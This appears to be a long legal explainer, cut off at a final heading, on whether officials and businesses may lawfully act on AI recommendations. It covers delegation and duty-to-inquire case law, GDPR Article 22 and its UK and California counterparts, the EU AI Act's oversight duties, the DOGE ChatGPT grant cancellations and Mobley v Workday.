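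Consent to an AI arbitrator is more convincing from two construction firms with lawyers than from a consumer who clicked "accept" to buy a game. If the seller's standard terms require an AI arbitrator the seller chose, the consumer has formally agreed but had little real choice. A court should look more closely at such a clause, especially if it allows no human review.

Litigants in court have less freedom. The injured worker and the warehouse company may settle for a figure that an AI system suggests, because the claim is theirs to settle. But they cannot authorise the judge to let the system decide the case, because the judge's power does not come from them.

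## When may a public official act on an AI recommendation?

A public official may act on an AI recommendation if the law gives them the power to decide, they actually reach a conclusion, and they consider the case properly, with enough information. A court can overturn a decision that fails any of these conditions, even if the recommendation was right. Most of these rules are older than computers, and judges have rarely applied them to AI.

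In the example of the injured warehouse worker, an AI system reads each claimant's medical file and recommends to a benefits officer whether to continue or stop disability payments. The officer approves 200 recommendations a day, including the one to stop the worker's payments. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each claimant. The number of claims gives departments a reason to work at this pace. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions dealt with the claims of some 24 million people between August 2023 and August 2024, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

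### Who holds the power?

Statutes often give ministers more powers than they could exercise in person. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a civil servant had requisitioned a food company's factory during the Second World War. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The English Court of Appeal held that when an official uses a minister's power, the decision legally counts as the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned that government could not function otherwise, and that the minister still answers to Parliament for what officials do.

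The benefits officer can therefore decide the worker's claim without a formal delegation from the minister. But a statute can require the minister to consider a matter personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had authorised the detention, but the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

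Applying *Carltona* to software would be a large step, because Lord Greene was describing responsible officials, whom a minister selects for their ability to do the work. His practical argument might seem to support the step, since no department can give 24 million people's claims much human attention. A minister can also answer to Parliament for a bad computer system, as for a bad official. But the principle explains why one person's decision can count as another's, and does not establish that a decision can be made without a person.

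American courts distinguish between delegating a power within an agency and delegating it to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had to decide which parts of their networks the established local telephone companies must lease to competitors. It left much of that decision to state regulators, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that it could not. An agency may let its own staff exercise its powers unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but it must show that Congress authorised it to give them to an outside body. The court worried that the public would not know whom to hold responsible, and that outsiders might have different goals from the agency's. Agencies can still take outside advice, as long as they make the final decision and do not simply rubber-stamp the advice.

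The company that built an AI system is an outside body, even though the system itself is not. Suppose the vendor sets a benefits system to recommend stopping payments whenever it calculates at least a 60% chance that the claimant can work. Raising that threshold to 80% would change the result for thousands of people. If the agency didn't know about the threshold, a claimant could argue that the vendor had made the agency's policy. The agency could answer that argument by choosing the threshold itself and recording its reasons.

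### Statutes that let a computer decide

A legislature can remove doubt by authorising automated decisions in a statute. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act allows the immigration minister to arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions and exercise other powers under specified migration laws. The law then treats the program's decision as the minister's. Section 495B allows the minister to substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working correctly. Australia's Business Names Registration Act also lets computer programs make decisions on an agency's behalf.

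Britain has had a similar rule for benefits since the Social Security Act 1998. Section 2 lets a computer make many of the Secretary of State's decisions, provided an officer is responsible for operating it. Parliament probably had calculations in mind, such as working out a weekly payment from someone's earnings. But the wording is not limited to calculations, so a department could argue that it covers a system that judges whether a back injury prevents someone from working.

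If the law allows a computer to make the decision, the department might not need the officer's approval at all. When a claimant complains that the officer approved the recommendation without reading it, the department could argue that the computer had lawfully made the decision. But the data protection safeguards for fully automated decisions could then apply. The department would also still be responsible for what the computer decided, and would have to find out whether it makes such decisions well.

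### Was there a decision at all?

The leading case on whether a decision needs a human mind is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which involved a form letter about a tax debt. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and by November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest.

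A tax officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with both men. He then keyed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, which it described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived nearly all of it and that the office could not decide the same question again.

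All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich still lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had never reached such a conclusion. He wrongly thought he lacked the authority to waive so much interest, and he had meant only to record an agreement about paying the tax.

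Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken their test from an immigration case about when a tribunal member had finished deciding, in which nobody doubted that the member had thought about the decision. Kerr accepted that the test describes how people usually make decisions, but said that this may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because automated systems already make decisions in bulk.

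Kerr would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work with authority to decide, and whether the letter would look like a decision to an outsider. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing the typist's mistake, it would still have been a decision. Kerr thought the same should apply when the mistake came from a template. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by giving evidence about what its staff had been thinking. The majority thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted this, given how much officials now depend on automated systems.

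The benefits officer would probably pass the majority's test in most cases. An officer who reads the recommendation about the worker and clicks "agree" means to stop the payments. Celantano, by contrast, never meant to waive the interest. But an officer who approves all 200 recommendations with one click has reached no conclusion about the worker. An Australian court could then hold that nobody had decided to stop the payments, unless a statute treated the computer's output as a decision.

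This would help the worker, whose payments should presumably continue. But it would hurt a claimant whose payments the same click had renewed and who had signed a lease because of the renewal letter, since the agency could say that this letter was not a decision either. Under Kerr's approach, both letters would count as decisions until someone successfully challenged them. The worker could ask a court to set aside the badly made decision, and the other claimant could rely on theirs in the meantime.

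Kerr's approach is therefore fairer to people who receive official letters, and it still leaves agencies some remedy for software errors. Kerr pointed out that Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as having no legal effect and decide again, though the tax office chose not to argue that in *Pintarich*. A later court could confine the majority's ruling to similar cases, because it concerned one tax power and a letter template, and both sides accepted that the power required a decision.

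### Did the official consider the case?

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had capped the fees of livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a full hearing first. The dealers alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and had relied on conversations with staff. The US Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", a principle that also applies to judges.

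Hughes allowed the Secretary to be absent from the hearing. An examiner could take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the person who made the decision had to consider the evidence that justified it. An AI system can therefore do much of the preparatory work, such as sorting the worker's medical records by date and picking out what each doctor said about lifting, as a junior official might. The officer may start from that work, but must still consider whether the evidence shows that the worker is fit.

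An official who reads only an AI summary of an asylum interview may never see what the system left out, which might include the one answer in which the applicant described being tortured. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two tools used in British asylum cases under several areas of law, including public law, data protection and the prohibition on torture and inhuman treatment.

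*Morgan* sets no minimum time per case, and neither do the laws on insurers' doctors. The average time per case can also mislead. The benefits officer could spend 20 seconds on each of 180 routine renewals, which takes an hour, and still have 21 minutes for each of the other 20 cases, which might be sensible. If the worker's file contained 80 pages and conflicting opinions from two doctors, a court would want to know how long the officer had spent on that file and whether the officer ever rejected a recommendation.

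A claimant may find this hard to prove. In the stockyard dispute, the dealers' lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had reached his decision. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court said that this questioning should not have happened, because courts do not normally examine an official's mental processes any more than a judge's. Courts make exceptions, for instance when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Nobody kept a record of the Secretary's reading, but a computer can record when an officer opened a file and when they clicked "agree", which may make this easier to prove.

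### Following the recommendation every time

English law also forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, which means committing in advance to how they will use it. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the government could give companies grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said a department that receives many applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

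An AI system can work like an unwritten policy. If it has learned from past cases that warehouse workers under 40 usually recover from back injuries within six months, it may recommend stopping payments at that point in nearly every such case. British Oxygen could argue for an exception to the £25 rule because it knew about the rule, but the worker and the officer probably don't know about the six-month pattern.

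Strictly, the rule against fettering applies when an official has a choice, such as whether to make a claimant repay money the department overpaid by mistake. Whether the worker is fit is mainly a question of fact, but the officer can close their mind to the facts in much the same way. If a new scan arrives that the system has not processed, an officer who says the recommendation is final has refused to consider new evidence. Instructions from managers could create the same problem. A target of 99% agreement with the system would discourage officers from treating any case as an exception.

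Even without such a target, people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) locates the problem mainly in partly automated systems, where an official works alongside the software, as the benefits officer does.

### The duty to find out enough

The most promising rule for AI cases comes from a dispute about English grammar schools, described in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association. A local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The Secretary of State for Education thought the new council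 was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that the Secretary of State's order was unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The Secretary of State knew that teachers had threatened not to help select pupils, but he had not found out whether the council could do it reasonably well without them.

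Huq argues that this duty applies to decisions made with AI, and that officials must inquire into the system as well as the individual case. This is because machine learning applies patterns from existing data to new cases, so its output is only as reliable as the data, design and testing allow. When a recommendation materially influences a decision, Huq says, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable. The amount of inquiry should depend on the statute and on how, and how heavily, the official relies on the system.

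Suitability is different from reliability. Suppose the benefits system was trained on insurers' records and accurately predicts when people with back injuries return to any kind of work. If the legal test is whether a person can do their old job, the system is reliable but unsuitable. Another system might apply the right test but give the wrong answer in one case out of five. The officer needs to know about either problem before relying on the recommendation to stop the worker's payments.

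An officer with 200 files a day cannot test software. The department would have to test each version of the system once and give its staff the results in a form they could use, such as a warning that the system performs poorly when a claimant has more than one condition. The officer would then be responsible for noticing that a claimant has, for example, both a back injury and diabetes. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly advises councils that, under *Tameside*, they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where an AI system's key inputs came from, whether they are relevant or how good they are.

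### How strictly would a court review those inquiries?

The duty to inquire is limited. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a group that included distant relatives of King Richard III argued that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury his remains, which had been found in Leicester. The court dismissed the claim. As Huq explains, it held that the public authority is mainly responsible for deciding what inquiries to make and how far to take them. Failing to make a further inquiry is not unlawful merely because the inquiry would have been sensible or even desirable. The court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

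Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is enough for AI. He thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely when the system puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that courts do not need a new standard, because what a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, information about the system can therefore become central to the decision. Huq also cites *Balajigari v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

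If the benefits department had bought the system and never asked how often it was wrong, the worker should win under either approach. No reasonable department would let such a system influence whether people can pay their rent.

The two approaches could lead to different results if the department had asked some questions and then stopped. For example, it might have tested the system on 500 old claims and found that 4% of the recommendations were wrong, but not checked separately for back injuries, where the error rate was 20%. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, the department could argue that it had made a reasonable inquiry and that the extra check was merely desirable, and it would have a fair chance of winning. Under Craig's stricter approach, a judge could decide that the worker's income was important enough to require the extra check.

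Huq's argument is practical, since a judge could adopt it now without changing the law. But it leaves the department to decide, within wide limits, how closely to examine a system that it has already paid for and wants to use. Craig's concern is stronger for decisions that can leave someone without an income. However, judges are not used to assessing error rates and might need expert help to do it well. Sales (2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, discusses the wider problem of where judicial review is and is not yet suited to examining officials' use of AI.

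### The humanities grants sorted with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled many grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled on May 7, 2026, that the cancellations were unlawful.

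NEH staff had rated the previous four years' grants for how far they promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then entered grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Each answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox copied the reasons word for word into spreadsheets, which became the basis of the final list. The government cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI, and others because the NEH had awarded them under President Biden.

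Some of ChatGPT's answers made little sense. It classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI because the project celebrated the architecture and culture of that period. A whaling museum's new pavilion counted as DEI because the museum wanted it to be "inclusive". A project on Chinese American veterans was marked for cancellation, but one for veterans in West Texas was not, because ChatGPT's answer was that it "focuses on veterans".

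Judge Colleen McMahon found that DOGE had itself made the decisions to cancel the grants, although Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chairperson and none to DOGE. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was only an advisory body. Michael McDonald, who was running the NEH, testified that Fox had prepared the list of grants to cancel.

The cancellations also violated the Constitution, because the government had punished grant holders for their perceived viewpoints and had discriminated on grounds such as race, religion and sex. The government suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers. McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for fake citations.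 She held that when the government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, they are its own for constitutional purposes.

McMahon also found no evidence that Fox or his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. Fox described the answers as an intermediate step, but the government could not name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with one. This helped to show that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's answers. Careful review would not have made the cancellations lawful, though. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, and his agreement was evidence that the government had acted on an unlawful ground.

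The ruling does not forbid officials from using a chatbot. If DOGE's staff had read every description themselves and applied the same test, they would still have lacked the power to cancel the grants, and the test would still have been unconstitutional. McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that the NEH has begun restoring the grants.

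McMahon declined jurisdiction over the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging American agencies, so she did not rule on them. Under that Act, courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency failed to consider an important part of the problem. The case therefore left open whether an official with the power and a lawful reason to cancel a grant acts arbitrarily by adopting a chatbot's 120-character answer without checking it.

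## When does the law treat an AI's output as the decision itself?

Data protection law in the EU and the UK can treat an AI system's output as a decision when no person has really considered the case. California will apply a similar rule to businesses from January 2027. In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, the majority found no decision because no official had reached a conclusion. The European test is instead what happened to the person. If a benefits system stops the injured warehouse worker's payments and nobody opens the file, the worker has been subject to a decision, and has extra rights because no human made it.

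### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a disability payment, for example, has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions it covers. The effect of a film recommendation would normally be too minor to qualify.

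An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. The benefits system uses the worker's medical file, so the agency would need either the worker's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent would be a weak basis, because someone who may lose their income by refusing has little real choice.

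The contract exception has caused the most argument. An online lender could pay staff to read every application, so automated refusals are hard to call strictly "necessary". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The proposal would have turned Article 22 into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and would have let a lender rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

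National governments resisted the first change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft compromise that left the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also kept the prohibition. But it accepted much of the second change by adding a clarification to the preamble, under which a lender would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. That would be a real gain for lenders, since a human could make almost any loan decision.

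None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the two sides can start to negotiate.

### When a credit score is already a decision

Organisations often put a person between the software and the outcome, then say that the person decided. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

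SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

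The Court of Justice said that Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

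Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to people like OQ because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the scoring worked. The court also held that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle", so a company breaks it by making a forbidden decision even if the person affected never objects. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The German court seriously doubted that one did, because the national statute regulated how companies used scores and not how SCHUFA produced them.

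The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, points out that the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. Different findings could lead to a different result. If a bank's staff approved a third of the applicants with poor scores after looking at their salaries and savings, the score would no longer play the determining role the court described.

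A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Suppose benefits officers agree with an outside company's fitness score in 196 cases out of 200. They may be copying it, or they may have read every file and found that the score was nearly always right. The reasoning in SCHUFA does not clearly separate these two possibilities, because it focuses on how much the score influences the outcome. This helps the worker, who can observe outcomes more easily than what the officers were thinking.

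### What the person is entitled to know

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice explained what this phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she might not pay.

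The court held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. It might help the injured worker to learn that the system would have continued the payments if a specialist's report from the past three months had been on file, because the worker would then know what evidence to get.

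A company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. SCHUFA's refusal to disclose its weights would therefore no longer be final, although a court could still decide that some details should remain secret.

### Uber's human reviewers

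Neither credit case required a court to examine what a human reviewer had done. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal did examine this in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged signs of fraud. Most of the drivers worked in the UK, but Uber runs its non-US business from Amsterdam. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees at its Kraków office had reviewed the flagged accounts. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

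The appeal court did not. It found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had given the drivers no proper chance to answer the accusation before closing their accounts. That chance matters because fraud software may detect only that a driver took an odd route, while the driver may know that the road was closed. A reviewer who looks at the same signals and never asks the driver is unlikely to discover the software's mistake.

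The ruling fits guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The guidelines require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a related judgment the same day, the court also treated Uber's systems for allocating rides and setting fares as making automated decisions. Setting a fare is a decision about the driver because it can determine what the driver earns that evening.

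### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22 of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or predict their behaviour.

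The new articles reverse the starting point for most decisions. A British bank no longer needs a contract, a statute or the customer's explicit consent before it lets software refuse a loan, but it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which have applied since February 5, 2026, as Huq notes. The bank must give the customer information about the decision and let the customer make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

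Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data. If a British benefits department let software stop the worker's payments based on medical records, it would generally need either the worker's explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest. The Social Security Act 1998, which lets computers make many benefits decisions, might supply the legal basis, but the department would still have to show the public interest.

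The articles do not define how much human involvement is meaningful. Article 22D lets a minister declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a certain kind of review does or does not count. A minister could use that power to stop officials approving cases in batches, or to protect a cursory form of review from challenge.

### The person who loses the safeguards

Suppose the department's software automatically stops one claimant's payments. In another claimant's case, an officer reads the file for ten minutes, takes the AI's recommendation to stop payments seriously, has no strong view of their own and follows it. The first claimant is entitled to all four safeguards, but the second is entitled to none because the officer was meaningfully involved, even though the officer might have continued the payments if the AI had recommended it.

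Huq points out that the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even where AI "materially influences the outcome". The second claimant still has other rights, such as an ordinary benefits appeal or a request for their personal data, and the officer still has a duty under *Tameside* to make reasonable inquiries. But Article 22C does not require the department to tell this claimant that an AI system was involved, and someone who doesn't know that will have trouble arguing that the system misled the officer.

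A reasonable case for the rule is that the safeguards exist to bring a person into the process, and a person had already reviewed the second claimant's case. A department that has paid for careful review would also gain little from having to offer a second human review under data protection law. This argument depends on whether the first reviewer can notice the system's mistakes, which requires evidence about how reviewers behave. It does not explain why the claimant should not be told about the AI.

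The SCHUFA ruling could narrow the difference in the EU, because it makes the strength of a score's influence on the result relevant. British courts may take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it, because the EU court decided it after the UK had left. Article 22A's requirement to consider profiling gives them some room to reach a similar result. A judge could hold that an officer who knew only that the system rated the worker "91% likely to be fit" was not meaningfully involved, however long the officer looked at the number.

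### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the duties described here. The rules cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, but not to public bodies such as benefits agencies.

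The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If a warehouse company used software to rank workers for dismissal, a manager would count as involved if they understood what the ranking measured, read each worker's record and could reject the ranking, but not if they received only a ranked list of names.

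If nobody passes the test, the company must tell the workers about the technology in advance, explain on request how it used the technology, and generally let them opt out. In some cases it doesn't have to offer an opt-out, for example if it lets workers appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance because the person treats the output as a key factor. The regulator dropped those words in 2025 after businesses objected to how much the rules would cover. The final version therefore has much the same limit as the British one, and a worker whose manager conscientiously follows the software has no right to opt out. Its advantage is that a company can tell from the three requirements roughly what its managers must do.

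### The AI Act's duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. These duties still apply when a person makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A benefits officer should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. The design must also help the officer stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

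These duties protect the second claimant better than Article 22C does, because they apply to AI that only assists an officer. But they cover design and staffing, so an agency could comply by giving well-trained officers a good override button, and an officer could still approve the worker's file without thinking. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but no general right to have another person decide the case again.

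The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products from August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026. For most applicants and claimants, the December 2027 date matters more, since the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone systems. Until then, people in the EU have to rely mainly on Article 22.

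### *Mobley v. Workday*

The United States has no federal version of Article 22, so Americans who believe software has treated them unfairly have to use older statutes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that screened applicants through a platform from the software company Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, according to his complaint. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

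American job discrimination law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that employers had made Workday their agent by letting its software screen applicants. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed him to pursue disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, quotes Lin's finding that Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process by recommending some candidates" and rejecting others. The law firm Akin Gump also stresses that the ruling depended heavily on the degree of automation.

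The ruling is consistent with the principle that software cannot be a legal agent, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company. A harder problem is that agents normally act under their principal's control, and employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that employers can still switch features off, change the settings, overrule individual results or end the contract, and that a right of control counts in law even when nobody uses it. This is a good answer, but it also helps Workday, because an employer that can overrule every result can more credibly say that it made the decision itself.

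Workday now relies on that point. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to undo that approval and to refuse to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined.

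Another of its arguments is weaker. Workday says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end that way, so to show that the software made no difference, Workday would have to compare how often similar applicants succeeded with each group.

Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as HR Dive reports, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. The applicants also have claims under California law, which the court allowed to continue in June 2026, partly because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Under that law, an employer's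 agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was an agent.

### A checklist for human review

These laws differ in scope, but they point to similar evidence of whether a person made a decision or only passed on an AI system's output. An organisation can check five things:

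- The reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, as California's rules and the AI Act both require. An officer who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it, has authority mainly on paper.
- The reviewer is competent to judge the output. The officer should know what a fitness score measures and for which conditions the system performs badly.
- The reviewer has the relevant information, including the file behind the score and, where possible, the affected person's own account. Uber's drivers had no proper chance to give theirs.
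- The reviewer has enough time to use that information. None of these laws sets a minimum, but an officer with 2 minutes and 24 seconds cannot read 80 pages of medical records.
- The reviewer actually considers reaching a different result. Short written reasons that refer to facts in the file are better evidence of this than a click on "agree", and so are occasional, explained disagreements with the system.

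## Does human review of AI advice work in practice?

Human review improves an AI system's recommendations only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. In recent experiments, people usually made better decisions with AI advice than without it, but when the system was accurate, they often did worse than the system alone. A reviewer who has all the authority, information and time that the law requires can still lower accuracy.

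### When review raises accuracy

Suppose an AI system recommends whether to continue or stop disability payments, and each recommendation is right with probability p. A benefits officer reviews all of them, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share w of the right ones. The corrections add (1 − p)c to the system's accuracy, and the mistakes subtract pw. Review therefore raises accuracy only if:

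(1 − p)c > pw

If p = 0.9, the AI gets 900 of 1,000 claims right and 100 wrong. An officer with c = 0.3 corrects 30 of the wrong recommendations. If w = 0.05, the officer also overturns 45 right ones, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. If w = 0.02, the officer overturns only 18 right ones, and accuracy rises to 91.2%. This officer's review lowers accuracy if it overturns more than one in 30 of the right recommendations.

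The condition becomes much harder to meet as the system improves, because the officer has fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more right ones to overturn. At p = 0.99, only 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the same officer corrects 3 of them. Even with w = 0.02, the officer overturns about 20 right ones, and accuracy falls from 99% to 97.3%. To break even, the officer could overturn no more than 3 of the 990 right recommendations.

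The sum treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. In the first example, the 30 corrections might all restore payments to people who cannot work, while the 45 new mistakes might all continue payments to people who can. If wrongly stopping a payment does twice as much harm as wrongly continuing one, the review does more good than harm even though accuracy falls.

An average can also hide which claimants the errors affect. Suppose 40 of the system's 100 errors affect claimants with two medical conditions, who make up only 100 of the 1,000 claimants. An officer who corrects 20 of those 40 errors cuts the group's error rate from 40% to 20%. Another officer could also correct 20 errors but leave the group's rate at 40%, if all 20 were in other claimants' cases.

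Finally, the calculation compares reviewed recommendations only with unreviewed ones. A department deciding whether to buy the system also needs to know how well its officers decide without it, because officers can make the AI's recommendations worse by reviewing them and still make better decisions than they would without any advice.

### Bail scores and the early oversight rules

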